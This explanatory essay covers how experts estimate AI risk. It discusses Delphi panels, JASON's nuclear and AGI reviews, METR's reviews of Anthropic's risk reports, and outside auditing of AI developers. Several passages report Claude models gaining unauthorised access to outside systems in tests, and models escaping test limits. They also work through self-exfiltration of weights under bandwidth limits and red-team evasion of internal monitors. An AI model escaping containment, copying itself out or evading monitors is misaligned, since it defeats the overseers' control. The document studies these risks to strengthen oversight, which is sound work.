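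Collecting these estimates is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. That scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, which meant up to 50 estimates per person, each with a best guess, a range and a level of confidence. After the first round, people with strong forecasting records led an online discussion of the answers, and the experts then answered again.

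For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied, so halving three quantities cuts the total to one eighth. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times higher than the simulated experts' estimate.

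In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the risk. In the other two it seemed to reduce it, partly because the simulated experts gave narrow ranges that left out the most expensive attacks. The human experts also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the starting figure and gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the AI they assessed is now a year old. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) addresses the remaining problem of how to test simulated panels properly before anyone relies on them.

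### Ask for the steps or the total?

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out both sides of this question in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. An expert can think more clearly about one step than about a whole attack. Working in steps also shows where a defence would do most good, and experts who disagree about the total can find the step that causes the disagreement. In one check, the team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three.

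However, experts often know how frequently something succeeds without knowing every way it can be done, so a list of steps will leave out some routes that a direct estimate would have included. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate different steps, so that the combined number matches no attack that could really happen. Small errors in each step also multiply. Five steps with a 50 per cent chance each give a total of about 3 per cent, but if the chance of each step is really 60 per cent, the total is about 8 per cent.

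Treating the steps as independent causes a worse error. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90 per cent chance at each of five steps, while the rest have a 10 per cent chance. The average at each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the five averages again gives about 3 per cent. The true figure is about 30 per cent, because the skilled attackers usually complete every step. SaferAI therefore asks experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. An attacker who has completed the first step is probably skilled, so the right answer for the second is 82 per cent. An expert who ignores the condition and answers 50 per cent will badly underestimate the risk.

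Splitting a risk into possible causes can also push the total up. Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, showed in 1994 that people tend to give a higher figure when they judge several causes separately than when they judge them as a group. A panel's estimate may therefore be too low if it breaks a catastrophe into many required steps, and too high if it breaks the catastrophe into many possible causes.

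SaferAI's comparison doesn't settle the matter, because both groups estimated steps. A fair test would ask one panel to estimate the steps and another to estimate the total, for events that happen often enough to check, such as ransomware attacks on small companies. Until someone runs this test, it makes sense to ask for both estimates and investigate any large gap between them.

### A Delphi on the month-long agent

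The officials' survey gives a very rough starting point for estimating the chance that, before December 2028, an AI agent will operate for a month on computers without their owners' permission. If the risk were the same every year, a 33 per cent chance over ten years would be about 8 per cent over two, and the middle half of the answers would range from about 3 to 24 per cent. In the earlier example, a removal team was worth its cost if the chance was above 10 per cent, so these officials would disagree about whether to pay for one.

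They were also judging a vaguer event, and most of the relevant news came later. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which advanced models broke out of their limits and acted against real systems. Breaking out of a test is easier than surviving for a month while people try to remove the agent, but a panel today would have to take these cases into account.

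A Delphi could ask experts for the probability of each step as well as the overall probability. Suppose the panel thinks that an agent trying to survive has a 50 per cent chance of getting suitable machines, then a 40 per cent chance of lasting a week, then a 60 per cent chance of lasting the rest of the month, which gives 12 per cent overall. Asked directly about the whole two years, the same panel says 40 per cent. The answers may be consistent, because the 12 per cent applies to a single attempt. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72 per cent. If the same defences would stop all ten, the chance is still 12 per cent. The experts would then know to debate how many attempts to expect and how much those attempts would have in common.

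The answer would be good enough for some decisions. If even the lowest quarter of the panel's estimates were above 10 per cent, the government could pay for the removal team without waiting for the panel to agree. But the answer would not be good enough for choosing between policies whose costs are equal when the chance is 35 or 45 per cent.

The outcome in 2028 would be weak evidence of how good the panel was. If one expert says 60 per cent and another 30, and the event happens, that outcome favours the first by only two to one. The organisers should therefore add questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a developer will report by June 2027 that its agent lasted a week on a test network while a team tried to remove it. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panel about smaller harms from AI and about losses from cybercrime in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). After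 ten or twenty such questions, a government could start giving more weight to the experts who had done best.

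## JASON reviews: independent scientists with access to secrets

It can take months to learn which members of a Delphi panel deserve more trust, but a scientist with the right data can answer some technical questions more quickly by calculation. The data may be secret, though, and the people who understand them may work for the laboratory or contractor whose claim is in doubt. In such cases the US government can turn to JASON, a group of about 70 independent scientists, many with security clearances.

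### How a review works

Physicists founded JASON in 1960 because they wanted to work on defence problems, as their teachers had done during the Second World War, without giving up their university posts. JASON's members still choose new members themselves. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that was then JASON's main sponsor, pressed the group to admit people DARPA had picked. When JASON refused, DARPA stopped its funding, and another Pentagon office took over the contract.

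A review begins when a sponsor puts a question in writing, and JASON can negotiate over it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, told Congress in a letter (NNSA 2020) that a plutonium study senators had requested was too broad for one summer. The two sides agreed that JASON would first write a short report and then consider a longer one.

Officials and outside experts brief the members, usually in early summer, and answer their questions. The members then spend several weeks, mostly in San Diego, doing their own calculations and writing. The sponsor receives the report and has a large say in whether anyone else sees it. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, has managed the group for decades. According to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), the manager's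 duties include handling clearances up to the most restricted levels and operating a secure facility for classified work.

JASON members sometimes invent technology as well as review it. WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On* gives the example of a laser that helps telescopes correct for atmospheric blurring. The Air Force uses it to photograph passing spy satellites.

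### Who pays for independence

On 28 March 2019, two days before JASON's contract ended, the Pentagon dropped its plan to award a new one. It offered to pay for a single study instead, which would have left other agencies unable to commission their own studies. An official quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* did not know the reason, and the office responsible would not discuss it.

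Members of Congress from both parties protested that the Pentagon was giving up "sober and sound advice" (Aftergood 2019, *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*). NNSA stepped in with a $5 million contract that June, and later extended it while the Pentagon worked to restore its own (Defense Daily, *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*). The Pentagon signed a new contract in March 2021, worth up to $47 million.

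JASON was still working in 2026. That March, the Pentagon ordered another year of support for up to $7 million, according to HigherGov. In May it began looking for an organisation to manage the group after MITRE's contract expired in August. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* shows that the Pentagon planned to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres because it wanted unbiased research.

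The Pentagon does not always require its advisers to be independent. In autumn 2026 it gave Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey roles in Project Meridian, a study of automated and AI-powered weapons. McQue and Bowman (2026) point out in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that Musk's company SpaceX and Luckey's company Anduril could benefit from the recommendations. Musk and Luckey may well know more about current technology than most professors, but an official who reads their advice has to work out how much of it serves SpaceX and Anduril.

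JASON has a milder version of this problem, since the agency under review often pays for the review. NNSA rescued the group in 2019, and that summer JASON examined work at NNSA's laboratories. JASON still told NNSA that the laboratories had given too little priority to studying how plutonium ages.

### Checking the weapons laboratories

In 1995 the Clinton administration was deciding whether to support a treaty banning all nuclear tests or to ask for an exception for small ones. Some officials thought small tests would help keep American weapons reliable. A JASON team led by the physicist Sidney Drell examined what the United States could learn from such tests.

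In a modern weapon, a plutonium explosion heats a little hydrogen gas until it fuses, releasing neutrons that greatly increase the yield. This step, called boosting, is essential to how the weapon works. JASON concluded that tests of about half a kiloton could be useful if they continued for years, but that tests too small to start boosting would add little. It had high confidence in the existing weapons because the country had conducted more than 1,000 tests, and it recommended careful inspection and maintenance to preserve that confidence. Clinton backed a complete test ban that August.

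The 2006 review covered the plutonium core, or pit, of a nuclear weapon. The pit is part of the primary, the first stage, which sets off the much larger second stage. FAS's *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that the second stage fails completely if the primary releases too little energy. Earlier estimates had put the minimum lifetime of a pit at about 45 to 60 years, so the United States might soon have needed a new pit factory.

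Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so only 0.3 per cent of it decays in a century. But each decay knocks roughly 2,000 other atoms out of place, so the average atom moves about six times in that century. Most atoms settle back into the metal's regular structure. The practical question is whether the remaining damage affects the explosion.

Scientists can study how plutonium ages without waiting a century. They speed up the damage by mixing in some plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times faster than plutonium-239. If plutonium-238 makes up 5 per cent of the sample, damage builds up at 0.95 + (0.05 × 275), or about 15 times the normal rate. The sample then accumulates 60 years of damage in about four years.

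The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories had studied both old plutonium and samples aged in this way, and JASON checked their work. JASON concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*).

This answer needed updating even though the physics was well understood. After 2010, researchers began to observe some effects of ageing. In its 2019 letter, JASON warned that the laboratories might be using computer models outside their valid range, and urged the government to start making pits again as quickly as possible. In the summary of its latest study, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), JASON judged that the plutonium was ageing slowly and that the changes did not call present performance into question, but that reliable predictions would require more experiments.

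NNSA tried to withhold even this unclassified summary, according to *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. NNSA released the summary in August and kept the full report secret. The group thinks the findings weaken the case for urgently making new pits, but JASON also recommended having the capacity to make them in case a problem appears.

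JASON can advise Congress on how fast the plutonium in warheads is changing. The decision to build a pit factory, for which NNSA has tentatively budgeted $25 billion, also depends on how many weapons the country wants and how much risk it will accept, and physicists have no special authority on those questions.

### The barrier in Vietnam

In the summer of 1966, JASON proposed a barrier to stop North Vietnam from sending soldiers and supplies into the South. Aircraft would scatter mines and small sensors along the trails through Laos. The sensors would pick up footsteps and engine noise, then radio the signals to aircraft overhead. Analysts would work out where the traffic was and send bombers. JASON expected this to cost about $800 million a year. It offered the barrier as an alternative to bombing North Vietnam, which a companion study had found ineffective.

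The military built a version of the system and ran it until the early 1970s. Much of the engineering worked, and at Khe Sanh in 1968 sensors helped American marines find and shell the troops surrounding their base. But the barrier did not stop the flow of supplies. North Vietnam cut new roads, repaired damaged ones quickly and accepted heavy losses. The Air Force claimed to have hit more trucks in one dry season than some American officials believed North Vietnam had. In 1972 the North could still invade with hundreds of tanks.

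JASON partly foresaw this, warning in the proposal that the North Vietnamese would learn to cope with the barrier, perhaps quite soon. Engineers could measure how far away a sensor detected a truck, and that distance would stay much the same until drivers learned about the sensor. But nobody could calculate how many trucks Hanoi would be willing to lose, and the value of the whole system depended on that.

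Another study from the war did not require a good guess about how much Hanoi would endure, because its argument depended mostly on where each side's forces were. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, from the Project On Government Oversight, describes how talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam had alarmed some members by 1967. Four of them wrote a report arguing that such weapons would bring little military advantage. Enemy troops were spread out under the forest, while American forces depended on a few crowded ports and airfields that would make excellent targets if the other side used nuclear weapons too.

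### Four questions about artificial general intelligence

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON to explain recent advances in AI and what they meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The resulting report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), is a good test of how well this kind of review handles AI, because it can be compared with the nearly ten years of events since.

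JASON wrote that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed". It saw a revolution in AI but no sign of one in AGI. It thought deep learning, in which large networks of simple units learn from data, might affect AGI "only modestly", and it advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI research modest.

The sponsor asked four questions, one of them in two parts. The table summarizes JASON's answers and gives the position at the end of 2026.

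| Question | JASON's answer | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have there been the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire general knowledge? | Generally no, since progress is specific to each domain | One model can write software, translate and discuss photographs |
| Can machines reason and plan in open, uncertain settings? | In some, such as city driving, but without elements of general intelligence | Agents often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more |
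| Does neuroscience explain enough for designers to create machines that people trust, or that represent users' goals? | No on trust; considerable potential on goals | Companies have built widely used assistants without waiting for neuroscience |
| Can anyone verify that AI agents will do what people want? | Methods are immature | Methods are still immature |

The first two answers were reasonable descriptions of AI in 2016, but it was a mistake to treat them as a guide to the future. AI has not caused a catastrophe since then, so JASON has not been proved wrong about the danger itself. But deep learning did lead to much more general systems, and the 2026 survey of national security professionals suggests that many people who advise governments no longer dismiss the risk.

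### What JASON saw clearly

JASON's answer on verification has held up best. It devoted a chapter to what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability, and explained why deep learning is weak on them. Training sets millions or billions of numbers inside a network, and nobody can work out from those numbers how the network will respond to every possible input. Two networks trained differently for the same job may agree on ordinary cases but disagree on rare ones.

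One of JASON's examples was a network that correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, with 57.7 per cent confidence. Researchers calculated tiny changes to the pixels that would push the network towards a different answer. The altered photograph looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. JASON argued that a network with so many dimensions will always have pockets of error like this, and that the Pentagon could not tolerate them as easily as a company selling photo software could.

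The report also has a short passage on "attention networks", in which a simple network saves effort by picking out the interesting parts of an image for a more complex one to examine. The passage could be mistaken for foresight because, five months later, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, a different idea and the design behind today's language models. The contents page lists the passage under "Signatures and Technological Surprise", but the heading in the body of the report is "Optimizations".

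A paragraph on language came closer. JASON explained that a network could learn language if researchers fed it sentences one word at a time and trained it to predict the next. It could then use what it had learned to translate a sentence or answer questions about it. Developers later used the same basic exercise to build far more general systems. Ordinary text supplies the right answer for every prediction, so nobody has to label it by hand. Yet JASON listed the need for large, labelled data sets among its main findings, with exceptions only for special cases. It did not discuss the effect of training a network on most of the text on the internet.

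### Why the forecast failed

The questions pointed JASON towards the wrong evidence. The sponsor asked whether certain things had already happened, and "no" can be the right answer a year before a breakthrough. The wording also implied that general intelligence would need tools for "knowledge engineering" and a designed structure for organising knowledge. A system that picked up general abilities by predicting text did not fit that description.

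Seventeen people briefed JASON over three days in June and July 2016. Nine came from universities, seven from government and only one, Peter Norvig of Google, from a company. Nobody came from OpenAI or DeepMind, the two best-known companies trying to build AGI. An official from the sponsor arranged the briefings, so although JASON was free to choose its members, it did not control what evidence they were shown.

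Several of the briefers who spoke about general intelligence, such as John Laird and Kenneth Forbus, had spent their careers designing human-like reasoning systems. JASON correctly noticed that this work was advancing slowly. But it treated AGI as a small research field with its own specialists and judged the prospects of general AI largely by that field's progress, while the advances came from work it classed as ordinary AI.

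Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers to warn about the risks of advanced AI, gave the last briefing, on the prospects for general intelligence, so the lack of a dissenter is not a good explanation. JASON described Russell's work on detecting nuclear tests but gave no argument for taking loss of control seriously. Instead it quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no cause for concern about an imminent threat. The panel came from the same profession as most of the briefers, so its agreement added less evidence than it seemed to.

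JASON could also have measured the opinion of "most computer scientists". Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 and published the results the following year. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These researchers mostly expected a good outcome, but few people would call their estimate of the risk uninformed alarm.

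All the briefings for the report were unclassified, and JASON saw none of the Pentagon's own AI development programmes, so it did not use the clearances that give it an advantage in nuclear work. Pentagon secrets would probably not have helped much, because the most important unpublished information about AI was inside companies, and a government clearance does not give access to it.

### The missing projection

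JASON's chapter on hardware contained much of the material for a better forecast, but JASON did not project the trend it described into the future. JASON noted that networks became more accurate as they and their training data grew, and that computing power was the main limit on both. A table showed that prize-winning image networks had grown from 7 layers to 152 between 2012 and 2015, and that the number of operations needed to process an image had risen about fifteenfold.

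It reported that developers sized their networks to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics chips. A good chip could do about 10¹³ operations a second, and two weeks is about 1.2 million seconds, so 16 chips could do at most about 2 × 10²⁰ operations in that time. In 2020 OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1,600 times as many, to train GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

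JASON expected each new generation of chip manufacturing to improve energy efficiency by only about 20 per cent, or 1.44 times over two generations. It expected more from better chip designs, but most of the growth in computing up to GPT-3 came from companies buying many more chips and running them for longer. JASON noted that the Chinese company Baidu could already use 128 chips at once without losing efficiency, and that only large organisations could afford much of the leading research. It did not ask how much those organisations might spend if the results kept improving.

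Such a projection would have been a warning rather than a proof. In 2017 no theory showed that a network with 1,600 times the computing power would be able to write essays, and not only recognise cats. Someone who extended the trend in image recognition might have predicted only better image recognition. JASON also erred in the other direction and overestimated progress, writing that policy now held back self-driving cars more than technology did. The company Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, and it did so in one American city.

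A careful reviewer could have given a range, explained which results would point to faster progress, and recommended another review in two years. JASON's plutonium work has been closer to this, with new reviews as the evidence changed. Some technical passages in the AI report were also more open than its summary. JASON wrote that no "clear, bright line" separated what networks could do from what seemed to require general intelligence. Its example was a street scene in which a passer-by might be about to put money in a musician's bag. No machine could discuss that question in 2016, but JASON thought a large enough dataset might make it possible, and it since has.

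Other people then made the conclusion sound firmer. In its summary of the study, FAS remarked that a robot revolt might always remain fiction. The technology site Motherboard ran the headline *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, although JASON had made no such promise. A Pentagon spokesperson told Motherboard that the department carefully considers all JASON reports when it decides what research to fund. JASON had earned that attention largely through work its members could check by calculation, but they could not check its judgement about AGI that way.

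### Claims that reviewers could check

A JASON-style review is most useful when the sponsor can state in advance what evidence would show that a claim is false. "Does this monitor catch at least 99 per cent of the harmful actions in this test?" is a much better question for reviewers than "Will AI become dangerous?", which is too broad. Suppose reviewers plant 300 harmful actions, chosen at random from an agreed list, and the monitor catches them all. A monitor that missed 1 per cent would do that only about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05), so the claim has good support for actions like those on the list. It has much less support for actions nobody thought to include, or for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

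The reviewers would need access to the company's models and records, as METR had to some extent when it reviewed Anthropic's risk claims in 2026. They would also need to choose some of their own briefers and publish their main findings without the company's permission.

Such a team could check some of the claims behind a forecast of whether, before December 2028, an AI agent will operate for a month on computers without their owners' permission. For example, it could check a developer's claim that its model could not copy itself out of the company's servers unnoticed because the servers limit outgoing data. The team could not say whether the event will happen, because that also depends on what criminals try and what companies release, much as the Vietnam barrier depended on what Hanoi did.

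If the model has a trillion one-byte parameters, a full copy is 8 trillion bits. At a limit of 1 million bits a second, sending it would take about 93 days, which gives security staff time to notice. At 100 million, it would take about 22 hours, so a copy could be stolen over a weekend. Reviewers could inspect the network, look for connections that bypass the limit, and test whether anyone responds to the alarm. These measures would not help against a criminal using an open-weight model.

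## Outside review of AI developers' risk claims

A company that claims its model could not copy itself outside the company's systems without being noticed also decides who may check that claim. JASON's nuclear reviews rarely faced this problem, because the government that requested them owned the weapons laboratories' data.

Those reviews were useful because JASON had access to the data, could find mistakes in them, was independent of the laboratories, and produced a written finding that an official could act on. Some AI developers now let outsiders review their risk claims in a similar way. The best-documented case is the work on Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

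### Low risk, but for which reason?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, and bases this rating on eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Another is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment.

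METR staff reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

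The reason a risk is low matters because some reasons stop holding sooner than others. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is badly misaligned, is able to cause one, and gets past the safeguards. At each of two companies, the chance that the model is badly misaligned is 10 per cent. At the first, there is a 1 per cent chance that it is able to cause a catastrophe and a 50 per cent chance that it gets past the safeguards. At the second, those two chances are swapped, so both companies face a risk of 0.05 per cent. Then each trains a new model that is certainly able to cause a catastrophe. If nothing else changes, the risk rises a hundredfold to 5 per cent at the first company, but only doubles to 0.1 per cent at the second. These figures are invented, but METR's judgement puts Anthropic closer to the first company.

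Showing that a model's capabilities are limited is also getting harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the two main models in the August report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

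The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Its comments before publication led to minor changes but did not change the conclusions. Five days before publication, Anthropic had announced better terms for future reviews.

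### Working inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and desks. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require some redactions.

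It became clear in November how much those redactions can remove. METR had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR's team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

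METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a real concern, since a description of what makes research faster could help a competitor speed up its own. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge for themselves which one to accept. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

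*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which also differed on the speed-up from AI. The public version described it as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible but less informative than the private wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

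Reviewers need the skill to spot bad arguments as well as access, and METR has shown that it has this skill. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish the claim, and accepted the claim only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

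METR has also done the kind of narrow test that suited JASON. In March one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI. Reviewers can repeat such a test after the company fixes the flaws, but nobody can check an overall rating of "low" in this way.

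### How independent is METR?

METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It is funded by foundations and individuals, along with some government money, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses. Those companies control both the credit and METR's access. Losing the credit would be inconvenient, but losing access would end much of this work.

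In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants may not audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules that apply to them.

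The objection about authority is the stronger one. Social ties might make a reviewer too gentle, but METR's published criticisms are hardly gentle, and readers can check the reasoning for signs of this. If a company refuses a review, readers have nothing to check. METR's reviews are therefore good evidence about companies that cooperate but no evidence about the others.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature. Companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to confirm or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra concludes that reviewers should work like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Outsiders could then judge the reviewers too, and a company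 would gain less from hiring lenient ones. JASON could serve its sponsor with a secret report because the sponsor made the decision. Decisions about AI involve legislatures, other governments and rival companies, which can do little with a conclusion if they can't see the grounds for it. On that view, the November redactions removed much of the assessment's value.

### Panels that see only public evidence

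The *International AI Safety Report* has the breadth that METR lacks. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers control the content. When specialists disagree, Bengio and colleagues describe the competing positions and the evidence behind them. They also note where evidence is missing and quote other people's forecasts, but do not estimate the probability of catastrophe themselves.

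The United Nations has a panel with an even wider membership, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 scientists and other experts serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, voted against the appointments in February 2026. The panel produced its preliminary report that July.

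Neither panel can require a company to hand over an internal risk report. This matters little for questions that depend on published research, such as whether models can recognise tests, and wide membership makes it harder for a government to dismiss the answer as one country's opinion. On the questions METR examined, however, even a panel with members from many countries would have missed the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring if it had read only Anthropic's public report in August.

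### The auditors promised for December

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI). Anthropic describes one commitment as a promise to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

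If the companies hire the auditors, they will presumably choose and pay them, which gives an auditor who wants the contract renewed a reason to report favourably. Financial auditing has the same problem, but accountants work to detailed standards and risk losing their licences. The minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring people who might check those controls.

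As Anthropic describes it, the pledge also does not specify what an auditor may see. An audit could mean reading a company's written safety policy or testing its monitoring system for three weeks. Under its own stricter criteria, Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A fee that depended on the company's goodwill would be hard to reconcile with the last criterion. A government could reduce this dependence by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

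### A standing body for AI

The newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* urges Congress to mandate regular outside assessments of whole companies. The assessors would see internal models and confidential information about how the company uses and safeguards them, and their final report would not need the company's approval. A legal mandate would answer Gyges's main objection, since a company could no longer withdraw access, but it would not create a permanent group of reviewers. A closer copy of JASON would also need members who choose their successors, and a budget that a displeased sponsor could not cancel as easily as the Pentagon cancelled JASON's in 2019.

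Members of an outside review team would be hard to find, because many of the people who best understand how companies train advanced models work for those companies, used to work for them, or own shares in them. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude much of this expertise, while a loose one would admit people who gain from a favourable finding. Relying on specialists only for briefings, as JASON did in its AI study, is also risky. A mixed team might do better, with insiders explaining the systems and outsiders writing the finding.

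Reports would also go out of date, because AI capabilities change quickly, whereas a plutonium pit barely changes in a year. METR published its October review 97 days after the cut-off date for the models it covered, and by then it had evaluated a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by about 37 per cent in 97 days, or by almost 90 per cent if progress is now twice as fast. Over a year, the interval between JASON's summer studies, it would grow more than threefold at the old pace and about elevenfold at the new one.

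This is most damaging to findings that rest on a model's limited capability. A finding that a company miscounts its survey answers, or that its monitors fail to detect a certain trick, stays useful until the company fixes the problem. Reviewers could also put an expiry condition on a reassuring judgement, so that "low risk" lapses once a new model passes a named test. That would require short, frequent reports and permanent staff.

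Any such body would be an attractive target for spies and thieves. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted end researchers refer to unreleased models only by codename (METR, 2026). Even so, it disclosed two security incidents from this spring (METR, 2026). Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and others later probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A body holding the secrets of every leading developer would need security closer to that of a weapons laboratory.

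### An intrusion found seven months late

Preparing material for outside reviewers can itself bring evidence to light. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them a real connection. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as serious.

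The delay of about seven months bears on whether an AI agent will operate for a month on computers without their owners' permission before December 2028. None of the four incidents is reported to have come close to that. But an agent could operate for several months before a developer that relied on similar searches noticed. Reviewers could measure this weakness by hiding a staged intrusion in a company's records and timing how long its staff take to find it.

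They could do so only at companies that let them in. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing such an agent by the end of 2028. The chance that at least one does is about 19 per cent. If a review helps one developer cut its chance to 1 per cent, the combined chance falls only to about 15 per cent. If all four make the same cut, it falls to about 4 per cent.

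## How intelligence estimates express likelihood, and how accurate they are

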